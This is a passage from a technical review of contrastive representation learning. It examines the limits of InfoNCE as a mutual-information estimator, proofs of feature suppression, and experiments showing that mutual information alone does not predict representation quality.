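Both failures also appeared with trained networks. Rakelly and colleagues used a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them and then trained agents on the representations. Representations trained on the third objective located the fruit poorly because the agent does not control the fruit, and agents using them learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In another version, the paddle had a gripper that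 had to be open to catch anything. The latest action alone decides whether the gripper is open, so its current position does not help predict its future position. Representations trained on the second objective predicted the gripper's position about as well as chance. Both gaps widened when the experimenters added randomly coloured circles to the background.

Like the animal's tag, the gripper is needed for the task but appears in only one view. The first objective avoids the problem by including the action, but it does so by keeping everything predictable about the state, whether or not any reward depends on it. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would work for every possible reward.

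### Too much and too little at once

A representation can keep nuisance information and lose useful information at the same time, even though the first fault seems to call for a smaller representation and the second for a larger one. Both can occur because the objective depends on whether both views contain the information, which need not match whether it is useful for a task.

The task is now to name both the species and the shape of the tag, which takes 5.32 bits. The score in the table is $I(Z_1;X_2)$, the highest score any encoder of the second photograph could reach when paired with the given encoder of the first.

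| What the encoder keeps from the front photograph | Score (bits) | Useful bits | Nuisance bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| watermark | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| class and tint | 7.32 | 3.32 | 4 |
| class, tint and watermark | 15.32 | 3.32 | 12 |
| class, tint, watermark and tag | 15.32 | 5.32 | 12 |
| class and tag | 3.32 | 5.32 | 0 |

The last representation is ideal for the task but has the lowest score. The minimal sufficient representation, in the third row, contains 12 bits of nuisance information and lacks the tag.

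Penalising information that the other view lacks pushes an encoder from the fourth row to the third, and methods that preserve view-specific information push it the other way. The 12 bits of tint and watermark stay in either case, because both photographs contain them. A designer could remove them by changing the views, for example by erasing the watermark and randomising the tint in one photograph, so that the pair would share only the species. But that requires knowing that nobody will need the tint, and it doesn't bring back the tag.

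## Proofs about the loss used in practice: a low ceiling and many equally good solutions

If an encoder already keeps the watermark and tint of the animal photographs, learning the species as well raises its score under the exact objective from 12 bits to 15.32. Practitioners cannot compute that score, so they usually maximise the InfoNCE estimate instead. With a few hundred candidates, learning the species barely raises the same encoder's InfoNCE estimate.

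### The bound and its ceiling

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information. The earlier argument by van den Oord and colleagues relied on an approximation. The steps below follow a shorter proof from *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019).

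Let $u_1$ be a representation, $v_1$ its true partner and $v_2,\dots,v_K$ the other candidates. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model assigns to $v_1$, and let $r = K p_1$. The InfoNCE estimate is the average of $\log r$. Let $P$ be the real distribution of these variables, and let $Q$ be a scrambled version in which $u_1$ is independent of all the candidates. Under $Q$, nothing distinguishes $v_1$ from the other candidates, so $p_1$ averages $1/K$ and $r$ averages one. Therefore $rQ$ is also a probability distribution.

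The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\|Q)$ is the average under $P$ of the logarithm of the ratio of $P$ to $Q$. It is never negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log r] = D(P\|Q) - D(P\|rQ) \le D(P\|Q).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between $u_1$ and all $K$ candidates together. If the other $K-1$ candidates come from independent examples, they carry no information about $u_1$, so the right-hand side equals $I(U;V)$.

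The ceiling of $\log K$ holds because $p_1$ cannot exceed one. Tschannen and colleagues used batches of 128, which limits the estimate to 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. SimCLR's default of 8,191 candidates per view raises the limit to 13 bits. Each further bit requires twice as many candidates, so certifying 20 bits takes $2^{20}$, or about a million.

### What the ceiling does to the animal example

Suppose the model has to find each photograph's partner among 256 candidates, so that the ceiling is 8 bits. The encoders keep only the watermark, and the critic is ideal. It gives the same score to every candidate with the right watermark and rules out the others. If $B$ of the other 255 candidates happen to have the right watermark too, the true partner gets a probability of $1/(1+B)$. The estimate is therefore

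$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \log_2 256 - \mathbb{E}[\log_2(1+B)].$$

Each of the other candidates has the right watermark with probability 1/256, so $B$ follows a binomial distribution with a mean just under one:

| Other candidates with the same watermark | Probability | Cost (bits) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 1 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 1.58 | 0.291 |
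| 3 | 0.061 | 2 | 0.121 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | 2.32 or more | 0.044 |

The average loss is 0.825 bits, so the estimate is 7.17 bits. If the encoders also keep the tint, there are 4,096 possible codes. The chance that at least one other candidate has the same code is then about 6%, and the estimate rises to 7.94 bits. If they also keep the species, the chance falls to 0.6% and the estimate rises to 7.99 bits.

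| What both encoders keep | Exact mutual information (bits) | InfoNCE with 256 candidates (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| class | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| class and tint | 7.32 | 6.80 |
| watermark | 8 | 7.17 |
| watermark and tint | 12 | 7.94 |
| watermark, tint and class | 15.32 | 7.99 |

The species alone contributes 3.30 bits, close to its exact value. It adds about 0.05 bits to an encoder that already has the watermark and tint, because those two are nearly always enough to find the partner.

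The order of learning therefore matters. An encoder that has learned only the watermark would gain 0.76 bits by learning the tint next, or 0.73 bits by learning the species. Once it has learned either one, the other adds less than 0.1 bits.

More candidates would help in this example. With 65,536, the species would add 2.85 bits to an encoder that already captured the watermark and tint. But two crops of a real photograph may share far more than the 12 bits of nuisance information here, and then the same problem would return at a higher ceiling.

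### Other estimators

Poole and colleagues compared InfoNCE with NWJ, an estimator without this ceiling, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. They tested both on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables whose mutual information they could calculate. InfoNCE gave stable estimates that levelled off at the logarithm of the batch size, so beyond that point its error grew linearly with the true value. NWJ is correct on average given an ideal critic, but its estimates varied widely when the mutual information was large and the batch small.

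They also built a family of estimators between InfoNCE and NWJ. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the ceiling at $\log(K/\alpha)$, with $\alpha=1$ giving InfoNCE and $\alpha=0$ giving NWJ. For a batch of 64, choosing $\alpha=0.01$ raises the ceiling from 6 bits to 12.6 but makes the estimates more variable. No estimator they tried was both stable and accurate when mutual information was high and batches were small.

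Song and Ermon proved how bad the variability can get. With an ideal critic and $n$ independent samples, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n},$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats. For 20 bits (13.9 nats) and 1,000 samples, this gives a standard deviation of at least 32 nats, more than twice the quantity being estimated. They proved a similar result, for large $n$, for MINE, another popular neural estimator.

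Song and Ermon also checked whether the estimates behave as mutual information should. Two independent images, each paired with a partly masked copy, should together give twice the mutual information of one such pair. InfoNCE and the other critic-based estimators in this test gave about the same estimate for two pairs as for one, unless the masks hid most of the image. They concluded that the practical success of these estimators may have little to do with maximising mutual information.

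McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that every estimator with a comparable guarantee faces a limit of this kind. Consider any method that takes $N$ samples and reports a number which, whatever the distribution of the data, is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. For $N\ge 50$, they show that with probability at least 96% the reported number is no more than

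$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The proof starts with a distribution that has a huge number of possible outcomes and builds a simpler one by keeping the most common outcomes and replacing the rest with a limited number of equally likely ones. With about $N^2$ outcomes of each kind, up to a constant factor, the simpler distribution's entropy is at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant, and its mutual information cannot exceed its entropy. $N$ samples will rarely include the same rare outcome twice, so samples from the two distributions look alike. A method that doesn't overestimate mutual information on the simpler distribution must therefore give a low estimate on both.

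By this formula, a million samples can certify at most 47 bits of mutual information, and certifying 100 bits requires about $9\times10^{13}$ samples. InfoNCE would need about $10^{30}$ candidates for 100 bits, so the theorem allows for better estimators, but the number of samples required still grows exponentially with the bound. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) cites a related limit as a reason to replace mutual information with another measure of dependence.

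These results concern guarantees, but a method can be accurate without one. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies. This gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it did better than the existing bounds in their synthetic tests. Training also needs only the direction in which to adjust the weights, which Poole and colleagues suggest may be easier to estimate than mutual information itself. The impossibility theorem therefore does not prove that contrastive training will miss a useful feature. The animal calculation is more direct evidence because it concerns the loss that training minimises.

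### When the negatives are not independent

The proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on $I(U;V)$ assumes that the other candidates are independent of $u_1$. If they are not, the mutual information between $u_1$ and all the candidates can exceed $I(U;V)$, and so can the estimate. Tschannen and colleagues show that InfoNCE is then neither a lower nor an upper bound in general.

They tested this with two correlated Gaussian variables. Each pair was the sum of a random offset, drawn once per batch, and noise, drawn afresh for every pair. Over the whole dataset the two variables share only 0.02 nats, because the offset masks the strong correlation in the noise. Within a batch the offset is constant, so it doesn't mask the correlation. The estimate exceeded the true value with these batches but stayed below it with independent samples.

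The estimate also depends on the distribution of the candidates. Suppose $U$ and $V$ are independent, so their mutual information is zero, but all the negatives come from a different dataset than the true partners. A critic could then identify the partner without using $u_1$, and the estimate would approach $\log K$. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) gives a similar counterexample, in which freely chosen negatives push the supposed lower bound above the true mutual information, whatever its value.

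Engineers often break the independence assumption on purpose. Tschannen and colleagues point to image models that use patches of the same photograph as negatives. They also note that van den Oord and colleagues got better speech representations when the negatives came from the same speaker. When all the recordings are of one person, the encoder can't use the voice to identify the right partner, so it has to use the content of the speech.

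This practice makes more sense if InfoNCE is interpreted as a loss from metric learning, a field that trains networks to place similar items close together. Tschannen and colleagues show that the two losses match when both views share one encoder and the critic is an inner product. Metric learning does not rely on a bound, and choosing difficult negatives is standard there.

### Many negatives: alignment and uniformity

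Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, studied what the loss itself rewards, without relying on the bound. They considered encoders whose outputs have length one, as in SimCLR's loss. These outputs lie on a circle in two dimensions, a sphere in three, and a hypersphere in more.

Let $z$ be the output for one view, $z^+$ the output for its partner and $z^-$ the output for a random example. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

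$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[z\cdot z^+] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{z^-}\!\left[e^{z\cdot z^-/\tau}\right]\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The first term is lowest when partners have identical outputs, which Wang and Isola call perfect *alignment*. The second is lowest when the outputs spread evenly over the whole sphere, which they call perfect *uniformity*, provided that some encoder can achieve this. The gap between the loss and its limit shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

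No encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite dataset. Perfect alignment gives all views of an image the same output, so the outputs are a finite set of points and cannot cover the sphere. The two terms still describe trained networks well. When Wang and Isola trained a contrastive encoder to place CIFAR-10 images on a circle, it put views of the same image closer together and spread its outputs more evenly overall than a network trained with labels did.

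Both terms depend only on where the outputs lie. Neither depends on which property of the image determines an output's position.

### Optimal encoders that discard a feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, turned this observation into a proof about *feature suppression*, where a model fails to represent a useful feature because another feature already solves its training task. They define an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same for every value of the feature, and as distinguishing the feature if different values always lead to separate sets of outputs.

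Their Proposition 1 states that, for any given feature, one encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses it and another with the same loss distinguishes it. The assumptions are:

- the features are independent of one another, and each is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output;
- the features together determine the input, and the input determines them;
- the alterations that create the views never make two different inputs look the same;
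- the number of negatives is infinite, and the encoder can be practically any function.

One example uses photographs of a dial with one hand, lit by a coloured lamp. The lamp's hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and the hand points at another angle. The two angles are independent and uniformly distributed. The encoder maps each photograph to a point on a circle.

An encoder that outputs only the hue is perfectly aligned, since two views of a photograph have the same hue, and perfectly uniform, since all hues are equally common. It therefore reaches the minimum of the loss, although its output carries no information about the hand. An encoder that outputs only the angle of the hand also reaches the minimum, for the same reasons, and discards the hue. The general proof uses the same argument for any number of features.

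So a network can suppress a feature even when training has minimised the loss perfectly. But the proposition shows only that such solutions exist, not that training finds them, and its assumptions are strong. In the animal example, species takes only ten values, so an encoder that represents only species outputs at most ten points, which is far from uniform. The watermark has 256 values, so its outputs can spread more evenly. When features differ in this way, the loss is lower for an encoder that represents the feature with more values, whether or not that feature is useful.

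Robinson and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that if the negatives in each comparison are chosen to have the same value of some feature as the true partners, every encoder with the lowest loss suppresses that feature. The shared value can differ from one comparison to the next.

With the dials, this would mean comparing red photographs only with red ones and blue only with blue. To minimise the loss, the encoder has to spread the red photographs evenly over the whole circle, and do the same with the blue ones. The outputs for red and blue then have the same distribution, so they contain no information about hue, and the encoder has to use the hand instead.

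An engineer can therefore steer an encoder away from a known shortcut by choosing negatives that share it. This also removes the shortcut feature from the representation, which is a drawback if a later task needs it. Because such negatives are not independent, training with them no longer maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the views. Robinson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in trained networks and designed a remedy that alters the representations during training.

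### Which solution training finds

When many encoders minimise the loss, the training algorithm helps determine which one results. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and tends to find simple functions. This is known as *simplicity bias*. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studied its role in feature suppression.

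They analysed a linear encoder and replaced InfoNCE with a loss that is easier to study, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}[z\cdot z^+] + \mathbb{E}[(z\cdot z^-)^2].$$

Like InfoNCE, this loss rewards similar outputs for partners and penalises them for random pairs. Each example in the model has a class, such as dog or cat, a subclass, such as fluffy or not, and one of several irrelevant features, such as a grass or forest background. Each feature has its own direction in the input space, and the feature's variance measures how much it helps to tell examples apart.

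Their first theorem on suppression covers encoders with too few outputs to represent every feature. With high probability, some encoder with the lowest loss keeps the class. But the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights, the *minimum-norm* solution, keeps only the features with the highest variance. For example, suppose two kinds of background have variances of 0.9 and 0.7, fluffiness has 0.8 and species has 0.5. With three outputs, the minimum-norm solution uses one for a constant term, which ranks as if its variance were 1, and the other two for the first background and fluffiness, so it drops species. Five outputs would be enough for all four features.

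More outputs do not always help. A second theorem assumes that nearly every example has an irrelevant feature unique to it, and that the alterations that create the views slightly disturb the class but leave this feature intact. The minimum-norm solution then does not encode the class, however many outputs the encoder has. One such feature would be a watermark unique to each photograph that survives cropping and recolouring. The theorem implies that an engineer would have to disrupt the watermark when creating the views for the encoder to learn the class.

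In numerical tests with the linear encoder, gradient descent behaved as if it found the minimum-norm solution, though Xue and colleagues did not prove that it does. The trained weights lost the class feature once an irrelevant feature had higher variance, and when the variances were equal, either feature could survive. Researchers still disagree about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours in the wider family of problems to which this one belongs.

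Training can also remove a feature the network has already learned. Xue and colleagues trained a standard image network with a contrastive loss that used 20 broad labels, and measured how well its representations separated 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell. Although this training used labels, the result shows that a network can lack a feature it was able to learn.

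Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate when a network will learn features more complex than a shortcut. They treat supervised learning as compression, which minimises the combined length of a description of the model and a description of the data given the model. A complex feature replaces a simple one only when it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. Their experiments on partly synthetic data followed this pattern as the amount of data grew.

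The theory is about learning from labels, but picking a partner out of $K$ candidates is also a classification task, so the same calculation can be tried on the animal example. With 256 candidates, knowing the species saves about 0.055 bits per photograph once the encoder has the watermark and tint. If recognising species made the model's description a million bits longer (an illustrative figure), the savings would offset the extra length after 18 million photographs. With 65,536 candidates, they would do so after about 350,000.

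Two other recent papers examine the training steps themselves. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) derives how learning one feature affects another under a simplified contrastive loss. The effect depends on how common the features are and how often the alterations turn one into the other. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) proves a winner-takes-all result for networks that match sounds to regions of an image. If two things in a scene make a sound, the one whose sound and image match better at the start of training comes to dominate, and the training signal for the other fades. The method uses a mask that strengthens this effect, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary InfoNCE.

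### Corrections to InfoNCE

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to the formula that turns similarity scores into probabilities. The usual exponential formula, softmax, is exact if random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each score and the candidate with the highest total is chosen. Gumbel noise has no upper limit, whereas cosine similarity cannot exceed one. Erol and colleagues found that, in a trained encoder, the scores of the most similar negatives followed a distribution with an upper limit much more closely than a Gumbel distribution.

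Their loss, WEINCE, blends the usual scaled similarity $s/\tau$ with a second term, $-\beta\log(1-s)$, which grows steeply as $s$ approaches one. It sets the blend separately for each image, according to how close the hardest negatives are to the limit. In linear evaluation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 51.15% to 55.97% with a ResNet-50. Gains elsewhere were mostly smaller, and accuracy fell slightly in one of the nine comparisons. The experiments measured accuracy on standard benchmarks and did not test for feature suppression.

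*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes suppression to the uniformity term. To reduce suppression, it proposes a variant of optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another.

Neither kind of correction can choose between the two dial encoders if it uses only the encoder's outputs. The hue and the angle of the hand have the same distribution, and each is the same in both views of a photograph, so the two encoders' outputs are statistically indistinguishable and any loss computed from the outputs alone has the same value for both. A preference for the hand has to come from the views, the choice of negatives, the network and its training, or labels. Xue and colleagues prove that labels can be enough in their linear model. When they add a contrastive loss based on class labels to the unsupervised one, the minimum-norm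 solution keeps both the class and the subclass, in a case where each loss alone would drop one of them.

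## Experiments that hold the information fixed and vary the representation

The proofs show that encoders with the same score can differ greatly in usefulness, but not how much this matters for networks people train in practice. Tschannen and colleagues tested this on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They split each image into two views, the top 392 pixels and the bottom 392. They then trained an encoder for each half to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between the two representations, using either InfoNCE or NWJ. The critic was bilinear except when they were comparing critics.

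They judged the top-half encoder by linear evaluation, with the digit as the label. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half gets about 85% accuracy, and small networks trained on the labels reach about 94%. All estimates and accuracies are averages over 20 runs.

### Encoders that cannot lose information

In one experiment, both encoders were RealNVPs, which are networks that are invertible whatever their weights. Invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged, so its true value was at the maximum for every setting of the weights. Computing mutual information exactly would therefore have provided no training signal.

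Yet the estimate and the accuracy both rose during training, and accuracy ended above the 85% for raw pixels. Since the true mutual information was constant, the training signal came entirely from the gap between the estimate and the true value. That gap depends on how well a bilinear critic can match top halves to bottom halves. The encoders learned to arrange their outputs so that the critic could match them more easily, and this arrangement also made them easier for a linear classifier to classify.

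Tschannen and colleagues then deliberately trained an invertible encoder to be bad for linear classification. They started with a RealNVP that nearly copied its input and trained a linear classifier to read the digit from its output. At the same time, they trained the encoder to make that classifier give all ten digits equal probability. They did not use an estimate of mutual information. When they froze the encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its output, it was much less accurate than one trained on raw pixels, although the encoder had lost no information.

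This proves that such encoders exist, but it doesn't show that contrastive training finds them, since Tschannen and colleagues needed the digit labels to find this one. The representation is also bad only for classifiers of limited power, because a classifier that could undo the encoder would do as well as one trained on pixels.

### Encoders that can discard information

Ordinary encoders can lose information, and Tschannen and colleagues tested whether training would make them do so. They used a network that copies its input exactly when all its weights are zero, and started training close to that point. They also added the same random noise to both halves of each image. The noise is useless for recognising digits, but an encoder that drops it loses information the two halves share. With the noise, the pixel classifier's accuracy fell to about 84%.

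They tracked the encoder's *condition number*, which is the most the encoder stretches any small change to its input, divided by the least. An encoder that copies its input exactly has a condition number of one. If the number is a million, the encoder stretches some changes a million times more than others, and recovering the input from the output requires very high precision.

The condition number got steadily worse during training, while the estimate and the accuracy both rose. Tschannen and colleagues conclude that the encoders were suppressing much of the noise. Suppressing it would not have increased the exact objective.

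The same thing happened with NWJ, which lacks InfoNCE's low ceiling, so the result can't be explained only by an encoder reaching that ceiling without the noise. The experiment does not show that information was lost. A network with a large but finite condition number is still invertible, so its true mutual information may not have changed.

### A tighter bound and a worse representation

If high mutual information made representations good, estimating it more accurately should improve them. A more flexible critic allows a tighter bound on mutual information, so Tschannen and colleagues trained identical encoders with each of the three common designs: a bilinear critic, a *separable* critic (an inner product of the outputs of two small networks) and a *joint* critic (one network that takes both representations).

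The joint critic produced representations barely better than raw pixels. The bilinear and separable critics produced clearly better ones, and the bilinear critic's were the best. The NWJ estimates were in nearly the opposite order, highest for the joint critic and lowest for the bilinear critic. The InfoNCE estimates were close to the ceiling for all three critics, so the evidence that a tighter bound can accompany a worse representation comes from NWJ.

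The critics' form is a more likely cause of the difference than their size, because the separable and joint critics each had about 40,000 weights. A bilinear critic can only add up products of coordinates, so the encoder has to put the shared information into a form that this operation can use. A joint critic can do some of this processing itself, so the encoder can leave the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) likewise describes the critic's design as controlling the structure of the learned representation.

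The joint critic gave a higher estimate of mutual information but lower accuracy. Its representations may have shared more information, or its bound may have been closer to the true value. It is unclear which, because these encoders, unlike the RealNVPs, could lose information, and nobody measured the true mutual information between their outputs.

### Different networks at the same estimate

Tschannen and colleagues also compared two kinds of encoder of similar size. One was a plain network with 238,000 weights, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The other was a convolutional network with 220,000 weights, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

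Instead of maximising the estimate, the experimenters trained both networks to reach a fixed value $t$ by minimising

$$\left|I_{\mathrm{est}} - t\right|$$

for $t=2$ and $t=4$. After 7,000 training steps both had reached the target. The convolutional encoders gave clearly higher accuracy at the same target, whichever estimator the experimenters used. Yet when they trained the two networks on labels instead, both reached about 94%, so the plain network was able to learn the task.

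The experiment matches encoders by their estimated mutual information, not its true value. Two encoders with an estimate of 2 nats each have at least 2 nats of mutual information, but one could have far more than the other. The experiment still shows that the estimate, the only value a practitioner can see, does not predict accuracy across architectures.

The comparisons of critics and of architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10, where a linear classifier on the pixels of each image's upper half reaches only about 24% accuracy.

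### Random labels on molecules

Suresh and colleagues ran a related experiment on ogbg-molbace, a set of 1,513 molecules, each with a yes-or-no label. They trained two graph networks with the same architecture, settings and starting weights. Both had to give each molecule a representation that distinguished it from the others. One network also had a second task, in which a linear classifier had to predict random labels from the network's output.

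Suresh and colleagues then compared the representations of every pair of molecules and found that neither network gave two molecules the same representation. Each representation therefore identified its molecule, so in both networks the mutual information between molecule and representation was the highest possible for this dataset, $\log_2 1{,}513 = 10.6$ bits. But when they froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the true labels, the network that had also learned random labels did much worse.

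The result shows that a representation can distinguish molecules without being useful. The random labels caused the damage here, so the result does not show that contrastive training alone fills a representation with nuisance information. The check for maximal information is also easy to pass, since a tiny numerical difference between two vectors is enough.

It is also unclear whether the other network was trained on true labels. According to the appendix, it was trained on the contrastive objective alone, but according to the caption of the results figure, it was trained on the true labels as well. If the caption is right, some of the gap between the two networks comes from true labels improving this one rather than random labels harming the other.

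The dataset is a poor test of what contrastive training contributes. In the main results of Suresh and colleagues, a network with random, untrained weights scored 75.07 on it, where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The contrastive method GraphCL scored 74.32, and both scores varied by more than two points between runs.

Suresh and colleagues found that the choice of final classifier also affects the scores. On other graph datasets, a nonlinear classifier considerably raised the scores of even an untrained network. Like Tschannen and colleagues, they recommend linear evaluation because a powerful classifier can hide the faults of a representation.

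### InfoNCE as metric learning

If mutual information does not explain why contrastive learning works, something else has to. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that it works as a form of metric learning. The connection comes from rewriting the InfoNCE loss. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the true partner's term gives

$$-\log p_i = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\,f(u_i,v_j)-f(u_i,v_i)}\Big).$$

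The loss depends only on the difference between the true partner's score and each wrong candidate's score. With a shared encoder and an inner-product critic, the loss is the multi-class K-pair loss, which Sohn introduced for metric learning in 2016.

Metric learning explains results that are puzzling if the aim is to maximise mutual information. An inner product is a poor critic for estimating mutual information, but it is a natural measure of similarity. Scrambling a representation invertibly leaves mutual information unchanged but moves the points, which changes the loss. This explains how training could improve the RealNVPs.

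Another test is to vary the number of negatives. More negatives raise InfoNCE's ceiling, so they should improve representations if a tighter bound is what matters. They often do, but Tschannen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Arora and colleagues in which more negatives sometimes made representations worse. Tschannen and colleagues also cite Sermanet and colleagues' method for learning from video, which closely resembles contrastive methods but was apparently designed without mutual information in mind.

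Still, an algebraic identity cannot show which description explains the method's success. Nor does the identity apply exactly to the digit experiments, which used a separate encoder for each half and mostly a bilinear critic. Tschannen and colleagues note that such set-ups correspond to asymmetric versions of the metric-learning loss. They ran no experiment in which the two explanations predict different results, and they call their own explanation only plausible.

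Metric learning also leaves the choice of features open, since the two dial encoders arrange their points equally well. An engineer who has labels can specify which items count as similar by choosing positives from the same class, but without labels, only the choice of views provides that information.

### More accurate estimates, no better representations

A more direct test is to improve the estimate of mutual information and see whether the representations improve. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) ran this test by making a small change to InfoNCE.

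They first proved a sharper limit on what InfoNCE can report. For two distributions that differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $D$ bits, the InfoNCE score with $K$ candidates is at most

$$D-\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2^D-1}{K}\right).$$

When $D$ is 2 bits, this gives 1.19 bits for 4 candidates and 1.93 for 64. The score therefore falls short of the true value even when the ceiling of $\log K$ is high enough. InfoNCE is still a lower bound on mutual information, but with a finite number of candidates it reaches the true value only when that value is zero.

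A second problem is that the critic can learn, only up to an unknown factor, how much more often two views occur together than by chance. Doubling the exponentials of all the scores in one matching game leaves the probabilities unchanged, and therefore the loss, so the factor can differ from one game to the next.

Ryu and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding the option that none of the candidates is the true partner. This option has a fixed score, which they call the *anchor*, so the scale of the other scores now matters. The trained critic gives the ratio itself, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over true pairs estimates mutual information. These estimates were the most accurate in their comparison, but using the new loss to train representations did not improve performance on later tasks.

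The experiment found no improvement, which is weaker evidence than finding that better estimates do harm. The anchor also corrects the critic's scale without making its form more flexible. The result still counts against the idea that contrastive learning works because it estimates mutual information well. Ryu and colleagues argue that it helps to learn the ratio in a structured form, such as an inner product of two vectors. Tosh and colleagues used the same ratio in their guarantee for linear predictors. But the ratio, like mutual information, depends on everything the views share, including any watermark.

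Ohl and colleagues also describe contrastive training as learning a distribution, namely the probability of each original image given an altered copy. Once an engineer has chosen how to alter images, the mutual information between an image and its altered copy is constant, but training can still raise the mutual information between their representations unless the encoders are invertible.

*InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) raises a more basic objection, that it is odd to justify InfoNCE as a loose bound on mutual information when maximising mutual information itself does not work. The paper proves that, with a particular prior and a deterministic encoder, InfoNCE equals the log probability that a recognition parameterised model assigns to the data, up to a constant.

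### The case for keeping mutual information

Tschannen and colleagues strengthened their conclusion between versions. In July 2019, they wrote that mutual information might account "only loosely" for how well these methods work. In the final version, from January 2020, they say the methods' success "cannot be attributed to the properties of MI alone", which still allows mutual information to be part of the explanation. They also ask whether maximising mutual information is a good objective and answer, "Possibly, but it is clearly not sufficient."

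The experiments are also small. They use halves of digit images or of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the networks in the architecture comparison are about a hundredth the size of SimCLR's ResNet-50. Useless invertible encoders exist at any scale, but the effect of a flexible critic might depend on scale. Some of the method's inventors also did not rely on mutual information alone. Linsker restricted the allowed mappings, and Hjelm and colleagues stressed in their abstract that "structure matters".

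Another defence is that the multi-view objective, with well-chosen views, is more specific than plain InfoMax. If two views share only the species of an animal, an encoder has to capture the species to reach the maximum. *Mutual Information guided Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses estimated mutual information to choose a second patch from the same scene, which it adds as a positive. In tests with seven existing methods on three image datasets, a randomly chosen patch sometimes helped but gave no consistent improvement, which suggests that the selection mattered and not just the additional data.

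That method measures mutual information between pieces of the data, so it does not matter that mutual information does not depend on how an encoder arranges its output. Good views can reduce nuisance information, but they do not determine how the encoder arranges its output. The RealNVP experiment already used the multi-view objective, and every encoder in it had the same true value of that objective.

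The most systematic recent defence is by Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*. They start from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, another lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(Z_1;Z_2)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{partners}}[T]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\!\left[e^{T}\right],$$

where $T$ is a critic. The first term rises when true partners get high scores, and the second penalises high scores for random pairs. If $T$ is cosine similarity and the encoder gives every input the same vector, the two terms cancel and the bound is zero. Without the second term, that useless encoder would get the best possible score.

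Sabby and colleagues use the bound to explain methods such as BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negative pairs. These methods hold one copy of the encoder fixed while updating the other, and add a small network called a predictor to one side. The main proposition is about these alternating updates. If the first term is concave in each encoder's weights, so that small uphill steps raise it, and the second term changes slowly, with a gradient no larger than $\varepsilon$, then an update can lower the bound by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.

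Deep networks are not concave in this way, except perhaps near a local optimum. Sabby and colleagues describe the proposition as an idealised justification, not a guarantee that training converges. The proposition concerns the size of the bound and does not cover which features an encoder learns.

They also derive a loss close to that of Barlow Twins, which penalises correlations between the coordinates of a representation. They use the inner product as the critic and approximate the second term of the bound using the mean and variance of the scores. When the coordinates are standardised, correlations between them increase this variance, so the approximate bound penalises duplication. Copying a coordinate does not change the exact mutual information, so the penalty comes from the choice of critic and the approximation. In simulations, the formula for the variance was accurate to within 1%.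 They prove that the error in approximating the logarithm is bounded, but not that it is small.

Sabby and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support part of the account. When they removed the second term from a minimal alternating method, the encoders collapsed to trivial solutions. Adding predictors prevented the collapse, even without the second term. SimSiam also collapsed without its predictor, but reached 88.43% accuracy when they replaced its loss with the full bound, against 89.68% for the original. They infer that a predictor stands in for the missing term. The results show that either one can prevent collapse, but not that both do so in the same way.

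Linear evaluation was also used to compare minimal methods that maximise only the bound with established ones. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| bound only, alternating updates | 88.61 | 70.73 |
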